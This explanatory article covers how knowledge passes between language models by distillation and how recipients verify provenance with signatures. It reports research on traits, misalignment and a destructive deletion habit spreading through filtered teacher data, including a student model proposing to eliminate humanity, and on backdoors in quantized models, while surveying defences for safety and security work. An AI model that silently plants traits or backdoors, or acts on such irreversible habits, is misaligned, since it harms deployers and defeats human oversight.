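# Provenance, signatures and verification for knowledge transferred between AI models

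## How one model's knowledge enters another, and what a recipient needs to know

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, of which even a small model has several billion. Training changes the weights in many small steps to bring the predictions closer to some target. Developers first train a model on a very large and mixed body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it for a shorter time on narrower material, for example so that it follows instructions or solves mathematics problems. An agent is a model that also operates software by issuing commands and reading the results.

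Much of that narrower material now comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, usually to get a cheaper model that keeps much of the teacher's skill. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, add that an open student can acquire abilities from a closed teacher whose internals the student's developer cannot access. The recipient, the organisation that decides whether to deploy the finished student, may have had no dealings with the teacher's developer.

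### Three forms of distillation

The simplest form of transfer uses the teacher's written answers. A developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, may discard the bad answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict each token of the rest. This requires only text from the teacher, so the teacher can be a closed model behind a paid interface. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that training an 8-billion-parameter student on a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. For agents, the written answers are logs of the teacher's reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. Luo and colleagues point out that keeping only the logs of successful attempts may lose information, because failed attempts show how the teacher notices a mistake and recovers from it.

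A written answer records only the tokens that the teacher happened to pick. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match those instead. Write $q(a \mid c)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $a$ after the text $c$, and $\pi(a \mid c)$ for the student's. In the standard version, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace back to work from 2015, training minimises

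$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c),$$

a quantity that is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose that an agent comes across a stale account, and that the teacher puts 60% on archiving it, 30% on deleting it and 10% on asking for a review. One written record will most likely show archiving. A student that matches probabilities learns the 30% as well. Over a large enough sample the written answers carry the same information, as Thinking Machines note, since the teacher would delete in about three records out of ten. But a filter can find and remove those three, whereas the probability of deletion sits inside every record of the other kind, where a filter that reads only the text will miss it.

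Developers usually apply both methods to text that the teacher wrote, which is why *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) groups them together. This is a weakness because a deployed student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. An early mistake leads to situations that never came up in the teacher's records, where another mistake is more likely. Song and Zheng cite a result showing that, in the worst case, small imitation errors add up to a total that grows with the square of the task's length.

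On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the teacher score the student's own answers. The student writes an answer. The developer then runs that answer through the teacher and reads off, for each token $y_t$, how probable the teacher would have found it. The score is

$$r_t = \log \frac{q(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}.$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it only 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to produce that token. A positive score makes it more likely. Thinking Machines compare the older methods to watching a grandmaster play, and this one to having a coach grade each of your own moves. In one of their examples, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The lowest scores fall on the tokens where the student's reasoning starts to go wrong. The wrong final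 answer is not penalized, because it follows predictably from the earlier tokens.

On-policy distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for whole answers. In figures from the Qwen3 developers, which Thinking Machines reproduce, distillation reached 74.4% on AIME'24 with 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as an increasingly common part of training and name Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as examples. It requires more access to the teacher than training on written answers does, but if a closed teacher's probabilities are unavailable, developers can have the teacher write corrections or critiques of the student's attempts.

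On-policy distillation makes it hard to trace where a student's abilities came from, because the student wrote the training text itself and there may be no file of teacher-written data to keep, inspect or clean. Developers also combine forms of transfer. In the mathematics experiment by Thinking Machines, the written answers came from one teacher, the scores from another, and the starting weights from a third model. A full history of that student would have to name all three.

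A model that learns from another can pick up more than skill. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 networks and compared students trained to match a teacher's probabilities with controls that had no real teacher. Often the students were hardly more like the teacher than the controls were. Where they clearly were, the extra agreement tended to be on questions the teacher got wrong. This is partly expected, because a control trained on the same correct labels already agrees with the teacher wherever the teacher is right. Most of the networks also classified images or sounds, and the only language models were very small ones trained on Shakespeare. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a student learns a teacher's skills without its errors.

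Knowledge can also travel without distillation in this narrow sense. A developer can copy a model's weights and continue training from there, or merge several models by averaging their weights. A developer can also share an adapter, a small file of additional weights that loads on top of an existing model and changes its behaviour. Luo and colleagues also count as distillation the procedures, software tools and stored memories that a teacher agent leaves for a student, which the student can use without any change to its own weights. A person can read a procedure written as a skill file. Because all these materials sit outside the weights, a recipient who examines only the weights may overlook part of what the teacher contributed.

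### A bank is offered an agent

A hypothetical bank wants an AI agent to administer its internal systems, including handling dormant accounts, clearing old logs and correcting file permissions. A supplier offers one with 8 billion parameters (weights), small enough to run on the bank's own machines. The supplier fine-tuned it on records of work done by another company's teacher model, after filtering out every record that contained a destructive command. The price is good and the demonstration goes well.

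The bank is invented, but the agent's history follows an experiment by Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They first gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher a bad habit of deleting things. They did this by fine-tuning it on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, until it chose deletion more than 80% of the time on tasks of that type. They then gave it harmless work, such as reading files, listing directories and generating reports, and collected 400 records. They discarded any record that matched one of 25 word patterns ("purg", "wipe" and so on) or named a destructive tool, and trained the student on the rest. Finally, they gave the student tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the terms of service, where it could choose either deletion or something milder.

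The bank has reason to care how such a student behaves, because deletion is irreversible, administrators' tools routinely permit it, and few tasks strictly require it. The bank would not find the habit by reading the filtered records, because none of them shows a destructive act. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave that name to cases where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that show no sign of it.

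### Origin, integrity and behaviour

The bank needs to find out where the model came from, whether anyone has altered the file, and whether the model behaves safely. These questions are easy to confuse, partly because people use "verified" for all three.

Cryptography is best at detecting alteration. A digest is a short number computed from a file, and a change to any byte of the file changes the digest. The supplier computes a digest for each file in the package, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key that only the supplier holds. The bank checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the digests from the files on its own disk, and compares them with the manifest. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), if the signature is valid and the digests match, the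 bank knows that the expected source published the model and that nobody has tampered with it since.

The supplier can also sign an attestation, a statement about how somebody made or tested a file, tied to that file's digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts signed claims into three types that match the bank's questions fairly well. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim describes something about the result, such as a test score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature therefore establishes who made the claim, but the bank still has to decide whether to believe A. If A turns out to have lied, the bank can stop trusting A, which penalizes A but comes too late if the bank has already lost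 its records.

Answering one of the questions leaves the others open, as model compression shows. Many people run a quantized copy of a model, whose weights have been rounded to fewer digits so that it fits on a smaller machine. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, observe that the original developer signs the full-size weights, while a third party usually makes the compressed copy. The third party can sign its copy too, but its signature would be just as valid if it had planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The bank would know whose file it had and that the file was intact, but not whether it matched the original.

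An outsider could check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections in one popular compressed format and found none that recorded enough about the software environment to do this. The missing records reflect poor record-keeping and are not evidence of tampering. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly after working out two settings that the publishers had left out. Digests can also differ without any tampering, because processors and compilers handle fractions slightly differently. A matching digest doesn't show that a model is safe, because the original weights may have been malicious.

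A signature protects a file only after it is signed. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. The supplier would then sign the altered file without knowing it had been changed.

Behaviour is the hardest of the three to determine from the file. *What's in the SOSS* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, points out that nobody can inspect a model for malware by looking at its weights. The bank can run the agent on test tasks, but a good result covers only the tasks it tried and doesn't show which teacher the agent learned from.

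### What the supplier knows

How much the bank can learn by asking depends on the supplier. An honest and informed supplier knows which teacher it used and what that teacher's faults are, and records both. With such a supplier, the main danger is tampering in transit, which signatures detect well.

An honest supplier may also not know that its teacher model has a flaw. Cloud and colleagues warn that companies could inadvertently pass on unwanted traits this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The source was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favoured answers with creature words over answers without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses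 but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The habit then appeared in answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI describes a loop in which outputs containing such words become training data and strengthen the habit.

OpenAI owned the models, the data and the rewards, and its staff could see the odd word on the screen, but the investigation still took months. If another firm had distilled one of those models in the meantime and signed a complete and truthful history of the result, that history would have included nothing about goblins. A tendency to delete things would be harder to notice, because it shows only when the agent has a choice.

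The remaining kind of supplier conceals something. It may hide a flaw, like the dishonest compressor in the example above, or only the teacher's identity, which a firm has an obvious motive to leave out if it harvested a US company's model against that company's wishes. A concealing supplier can sign a false history as easily as a true one. The bank does not know in advance which kind of supplier it has, and signatures from all of them would check out equally well.

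### Six views on acceptance

The literature offers six bases for the bank's decision, and most authors support more than one. CoSAI, for example, recommends signing and, in the same document, requires producers to test rigorously as well.

- Clean training data: the student is fit to accept if the supplier has removed unsafe material from the teacher's records.
- A signed record: the supplier should sign a history of the starting weights, teachers, data and training steps, so that the bank knows what it is getting and who answers for it.
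- A proof of the training run: the supplier should provide evidence, which others can check without taking its word, that the stated training produced these weights.
- Traces in the finished model: an examiner should infer the model's descent from its weights or its answers, whatever the paperwork claims.
- Marks in the teacher's outputs: the teacher's developer should plant a statistical pattern in what the teacher writes, so that students carry a detectable sign of it.
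- Tests of the student: the bank should judge the agent by what it does under examination, wherever it came from.

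## Cleaning the teacher's data before training

Suppliers commonly clean a teacher's records before training a student on them, and they have good reasons to. The records are text, so a person can read them, and a program can search them for suspect words almost instantly. A recipient who holds the records can repeat the search without trusting the supplier. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, add that the effect of filtering lasts. Safety training on a finished model tends to hide a behaviour without removing the ability behind it, and hostile fine-tuning can easily bring the behaviour back. Filtering removes the source of the behaviour, and they count it among the few measures shown to resist such tampering.

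Filtering catches what is visible in the meaning of the text. A record of the teacher purging an account could teach any student to purge accounts, whatever its starting weights, but a filter can remove that record. A search for creature words would have found much of the material that spread OpenAI's goblins. Looser associations are harder to remove but can still be searched for. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed between different base models through ordinary written answers. The filtered text still contained hints of the preference, which a better filter might have found.

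The case for filtering is much weaker if a trait can travel through text that contains no hint of it.

### From owls to numbers and back

Cloud and colleagues, in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, tested this with a teacher and a student that started from the same base model. In the main experiment, that was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every exchange, to tell one copy that it loved owls. They then had this teacher continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that broke a strict number format, which left lists such as "285, 574, 384". They fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on these lists without the system prompt and asked it 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

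Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite animal, the owl, more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on number lists alone therefore does not explain the preference. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

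Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing the harmless fondness for owls with misalignment. They fine-tuned the teacher on insecure code, which led it to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. The student still became misaligned after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. The student again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. One student, quoted in Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. The overall effect was much less dramatic than such examples. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes the misalignment that subliminal learning transfers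 as statistically significant but modest, and as a general drift with no specific aim.

Cloud and colleagues then looked for the trait in the data. They asked language models to classify the lists, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference, and went through many examples by hand. None of these methods revealed the trait reliably.

The best evidence that the lists contain no hidden meaning is that their effect depends on the student model. Lists written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher had no reliable effect on a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had meant "owl", a different competent model should have learned that too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights. Cloud told Brodsky, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, that developers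 need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings. However, those settings include the common case in which a company trains a new version of a model on an older version's outputs.

Number lists are unusual training material. Gisler and colleagues instead tested ordinary English with its meaning fixed in advance. They told teacher models that each had a favourite animal to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects while preserving the exact meaning. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity and rejected any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1, and a keyword filter removed mentions of animals. Students of the teacher that preferred dolphins still named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and about 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants, while the result for owls was too uncertain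 to count as a gain. In a further test, the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences hostile to them, including one that called them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A filter that kept only texts opposed to a trait would have passed all of these paraphrases.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the base model matters. Training works by gradient descent, which at each step shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If a student and a teacher began with identical weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs.

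The teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + d$, where $\theta_0$ is the shared initialisation and $d$ is the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. A model with weights $\theta$ produces outputs $f(x;\theta)$ on an input $x$.

1. Because $d$ is small, the teacher's outputs on $x$ differ from the original model's by approximately $Jd$. Here $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, calculated at $\theta_0$.
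2. The student still has the weights $\theta_0$, so $Jd$ is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's.
3. A gradient step that reduces half the square of this gap changes the student's weights by $s = \eta J^\top J d$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. The table $J$ appears twice, because the teacher's change passes through it from weights to outputs, and the student's correction passes back through it from outputs to weights.
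4. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

$$d^\top s = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's change made no difference to its outputs on $x$. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some objective, such as naming owls, then a student step that overlaps with $d$ improves the student on that objective too. The argument doesn't depend on the subject of $x$, so it applies to numbers as well as to essays about birds.

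For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ sets its preference for owls and $a + b$ is its output on number prompts. The teacher's training raises $a$ by 0.1, which also raises its output on numbers by 0.1. When a student with the same starting weights trains to match that output, gradient descent raises both weights by 0.05. The student's preference for owls therefore increases, although it trained only on numbers. If the student instead comes from a different base model, whose output on number prompts is $b - a$, raising that output lowers $a$ and reduces its preference for owls. With different starting points, the two tables in step 3 no longer match, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

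The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Teacher and student must start from the same weights and move only a little from them, and the link to the trait covers only a teacher that took a single step. The student must also imitate the teacher's numerical outputs. A student trained on written tokens gets the same pull only on average over many samples. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect or cover the thousands of steps in real training. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same non-negative pull by following the student's predictions instead of its weights. In that analysis, part of the pull survives over many steps, but other terms with no guaranteed sign also appear.

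### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a much simpler network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initialisation as the teacher and was trained only on images of random noise, to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

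At each training step, Kitkana and Arora also compared the direction that would best imitate the spare outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two agreed on about 78% of steps, but only barely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This slight bias was enough for the student to learn to recognise digits. When they removed the agreeing part from every step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. To remove that part, they needed labelled digits, which amounts to knowing the trait.

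How much gets through depends on which outputs the student imitates. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained networks to recognise both digits and clothing, and gave the teacher a hidden fault that made it confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same network without the fault and imitated only the teacher's digit outputs, on real digit images. In convolutional networks, the usual type for images, almost none of the fault came through. In a very narrow network of a simpler type, the student confused the two about 41% as often as its teacher, and wider versions passed on less of the fault. The noise experiment is therefore a favourable case for transfer. Language models may be closer to that case because they use a single set of outputs for every subject, but Zhang and Chen did not test them.

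### What carries the trait

Researchers have proposed three carriers for the trait in language models. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed the first, token entanglement. A model's last layer has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so it cannot raise the probability of one token without also raising some unrelated ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which raising the probability of either "owl" or "087" raises the other, and a prompt containing "087" can make a model favour owls. On this account, a teacher that favours owls writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student that learns to do the same comes to favour owls more.

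Schrodi and colleagues found the signal in divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits, given the same text so far, would choose different continuations. Such positions are rare because the prompt mostly determines what comes next, as Morgulis and Hewitt explain, but occasionally several tokens are about equally likely and the trait determines which one the teacher chooses. Divergence tokens made up about 10% of the data in the experiments of Weckbecker and colleagues. Masking them, which means leaving them in the text but excluding them from the training target, mostly stops the transfer. Schrodi and colleagues also found that traits still transfer when the student trains only on tokens that are not entangled with the trait, so entanglement may contribute to transfer but isn't necessary for it.

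In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models to study how a teacher's preference for cats passes to a student trained on the number lists it generates. They used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) to shift its behaviour. They calculated the vector by subtracting the activations under a neutral system prompt from those under a cat-loving one. Adding it to a teacher with no cat prompt was enough to make the teacher's number lists transmit the preference, and removing it from a teacher with the prompt stopped nearly all the transmission. Training on the lists gave the student a closely similar vector, and resetting that part of the student's activations removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

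This account also suggests why filters fail. A cat vector makes a model talk about cats, which any reader can see, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model's weights. Filtering removes the talk about cats and leaves the shifts, which lead back to the cat vector only in a student with the same or similar weights. The account predicts that an animal will not transfer through numbers if its vector cannot steer the model directly. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that those whose vectors could not steer the model, such as giraffes and frogs, did not transfer.

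Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, support half of this explanation and dispute the other half. If a model trained to prefer cats produced its numbers through learned associations, for example more nines because cats have nine lives, then random noise in the weights should blur the associations and weaken the transfer. When they added noise to the model that both teacher and student started from, the transfer instead became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama. This suggests that the transfer depends on accidental features of the weights. But they found a steering vector in the student only when they had used one to give the teacher its trait, and students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without one. The two groups ran their main experiments on different models, and the disagreement is unresolved.

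It is also unclear how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter instead. In their experiments, the effect peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student, trained under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under the model's default prompt. However, Morgulis and Hewitt trained all the weights and still obtained transfer when they used a trained steering vector to give the teacher its trait. Steering the teacher worked on four models, while prompting it had a meaningful effect on only one of them. Transfer through a prompted teacher therefore looks fragile, but a supplier who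 wanted to plant a trait could use a steering vector instead.

### Traits that change on the way

The student may end up with a somewhat different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal, trained students with the same base model on the teachers' filtered outputs, and measured how the probability of every answer in the category changed. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 a closely related answer did.

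A student may also fail to inherit its teacher's attitude towards a subject. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by cat-hating teachers. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students of crimson-hating teachers named as a favourite in only 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of crimson-loving teachers. These are minor preferences in small models, and we can only guess whether a habit such as deleting accounts would spread to related habits. But a supplier who knows a teacher's fault cannot assume that the student will have exactly the same one.

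### Defences that work on the data

Ordinary filters search the data for words or meanings. Newer defences use a model to measure how the data would affect a student model, and they differ most in what the user has to know beforehand.

Many defences require the user to know or suspect which trait is being transferred. Inoculation prompting, for example, adds an instruction that evokes the trait to the training examples, so that the student has less need to absorb it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a limit on how far training may move the student in the direction of the trait, which suppressed the transfer and preserved performance on the task. Weckbecker and colleagues tested data attribution, which estimates how much each token or example contributed to a chosen behaviour. The user supplies questions with the suspected favourite animal as the answer, and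 the method ranks the data by how strongly training on each item pushes the student towards such answers.

The results were uneven. For a dog preference in a Qwen model, the top-ranked 10% of tokens had as much effect as the whole dataset, so the method had found the right ones. For an elephant preference in the same model, the ranking separated influential tokens from the rest less clearly. Removing whole examples, as an ordinary filter does, worked less well than masking single tokens, and in OLMo, an open model, the ranking of examples was close to useless for most animals. Divergence tokens gave the best results overall, but finding them requires comparison teachers with other traits, and someone who doesn't know what an attacker intended may be unable to build suitable ones.

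*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a dataset before training a model on it. The method averages the model's internal representations of the data, amplifies the average and feeds it back into the model to see how its answers shift. Morgulis and Hewitt point out that the user must still know the broad topic, such as animals or politicians, to ask the right questions.

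Some methods work even when the trait's topic is unknown. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the base model and trained a single steering vector to reproduce the teacher's number lists. This vector closely matched the one they had used on the teacher, and when they added it to the model's activations on neutral prompts, the answers revealed the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, which recovers a readable prompt from the data. When number lists from animal-loving teachers were diluted with harmless ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to acquire the preference, which would make it a useful warning for a supplier. Liminal training also needs no knowledge of the trait. It keeps the student close to the base model early in training, then gradually relaxes that constraint. Its inventors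 report success in small language models, but in the digit experiment Kitkana and Arora found that it only delayed the effect, and accuracy still reached 49.0%.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, set out to find a trait that nobody has named by comparing several datasets from one teacher. In their method, STIFLE, the user fine-tunes the base model separately on each dataset and records the resulting change in weights. They reason that a trait affects everything the teacher writes to about the same degree, whereas skills vary with the task. Suppose that three datasets move the student by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 10 and 0 units in the direction of mathematics. The average change points mostly towards mathematics (4 units against 1). Dividing each average by its variance reverses the order, giving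 about 150 for the trait and 0.2 for mathematics. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average change and $S$ for the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Egan and colleagues prove that this estimate is close to the true direction if, across datasets, the trait varies independently of the skills and much less than any of them. They tested the method on ten kinds of task, including number lists, lists of minerals and news summaries, by estimating the direction from nine and applying it to the tenth. Subtracting the right amount of this direction removed the animal preference with almost no loss of performance. Subtracting five to eight times that amount made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an examiner could identify the trait without guessing.

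STIFLE was tested on one 7-billion-parameter model with small adapters, and on animal preferences that a single system prompt produced in every task. The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, and somebody has to interpret it. A backdoor would probably be harder to find, because it need not affect all of the teacher's writing equally. Egan and colleagues leave such conditional traits to future work. Amjith and colleagues need only one student. They translate the change in its weights into words, which identified the trait in nearly every case they tried, again with simple preferences.

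A supplier can readily use these methods because it has the base model and can often collect several datasets from the same teacher. The bank could run STIFLE itself only if the supplier named the base model and provided several of the teacher's datasets. After showing how much gets through a strict filter, Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it.

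## Recording and signing a model's history

STIFLE and some of the other defences described above depend on facts that a student's file does not contain. Someone who took part in the training has to record those facts and tie them to the file, so that nobody can later swap the file or change the facts.

The tools for recording and signing a model's history come from software security. Most programs contain components written by strangers, and an attacker who alters one component can reach everyone who uses it. In 2020, attackers got malicious code into an update that the software company SolarWinds then signed and sent to its customers. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that models have the same weakness. They compare training code to a program's source code, training data to its components, and the training run to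 the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program.

Some of these attacks have already happened. Impostors have published models under names that resemble those of well-known organisations, and researchers have found more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models. In another search, researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site, which could have let an attacker publish models from other people's accounts.

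Publishers usually describe a model in a model card, a document that covers its intended uses, test results and risks. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that nothing stops a publisher from lying in a model card, and that cards are often vague about training data. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) add that publishers rarely bind such claims cryptographically to the files they describe.

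### Signing a model step by step

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the main standard for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of its software in April 2025, and the written specification followed in June. OMS works with several kinds of key, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a signing service first built for open-source software. The supplier of the bank's student would use Sigstore as follows.

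1. **Compute a digest of each file.** The package contains the weights, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The software can cut a large file into chunks $C_1, \dots, C_n$, normally of one gigabyte, and compute $H(H(C_1)\,\Vert\,\cdots\,\Vert\,H(C_n))$. Here $H$ is the function that produces a digest, and $\Vert$ means joining end to end.
2. **List the digests in a manifest.** A single manifest covers the whole package, so nobody can pair the genuine weights with an altered configuration file. A recipient who needs only some of the files can check just those.
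3. **Sign the manifest.** A private key that a company keeps for years may leak. With Sigstore, the signer instead logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and the software creates a fresh pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that login and typically expires after ten minutes. The signer never needs the private key again.
4. **Log the signature publicly.** The software sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones. Rekor returns a proof that it has recorded the entry.
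5. **Verify on receipt.** The bank decides whose identity it expects, then checks the certificate, the signature and the log's proof. Finally, it recomputes the digests from its own copy of the files. CoSAI recommends checking again just before loading the model.

The proof in step 4 is short even though the log is long. Rekor combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. With four entries, the root is

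$$R = H\big(H(h_1\Vert h_2)\,\Vert\,H(h_3\Vert h_4)\big).$$

Rekor proves that $h_3$ is in the log by supplying $h_4$ and $H(h_1\Vert h_2)$, from which anyone can recompute $R$. In a log with a billion entries, each proof needs only about 30 digests.

The log helps people notice misuse but does not prevent it. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a company that monitors the log can spot a rogue insider who signs a model in its name. The log also makes it harder to slip one customer a special version, because the signature on that version would appear in the public log. Both protections depend on somebody monitoring the log. A supplier who uses OMS with a plain key instead of Sigstore has no such log, and the bank must find out by other means whose key it is.

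Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge the objections that signing adds too much overhead and that the field's tools are changing too fast for it. On a large server, they hashed and signed Llama-3.1-8B, a model the size of the bank's student, in about 1.5 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, because its 2.3 terabytes of files did not fit in the server's memory and reading from disk is slow. Computing digests took up nearly all of that time. They also argue that model hubs can adopt signing without waiting for everything else to settle.

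### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Earlier signing schemes had little success. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with a personal key, but studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of its models used this option. PyPI, the main repository for Python software, offered a similar option but dropped it in 2023, partly because few people used it.

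A hub could avoid this problem by signing on the publisher's behalf. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's model hub, Kaggle, which signs each model automatically during upload and uses the uploader's account as the identity. The publisher has nothing extra to do. However, the signature covers only what reached the hub, so it does not protect against an insider who altered the model after training. Someone with a stolen access token might also upload a malicious model and receive a valid signature in the victim's name. The victim's best chance of noticing would be to check the public log.

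A signature is also useless until somebody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that organisations still have to set up checks on downloaded models by hand. A tool for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, verifies a model's OMS signature before the program that uses the model starts. It does this only for programs that an administrator has labelled for checking.

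### Recording how a model was made

Meiklejohn and colleagues call model signing a useful first step, but say that signing alone gives the user no information about how a model was produced or what it does. The OMS format has room for additional fields, but in 2025 Maruseac and colleagues still listed supporting them, and using them to record training data sources, as future work. The supplier therefore needs other formats to record the student's history.

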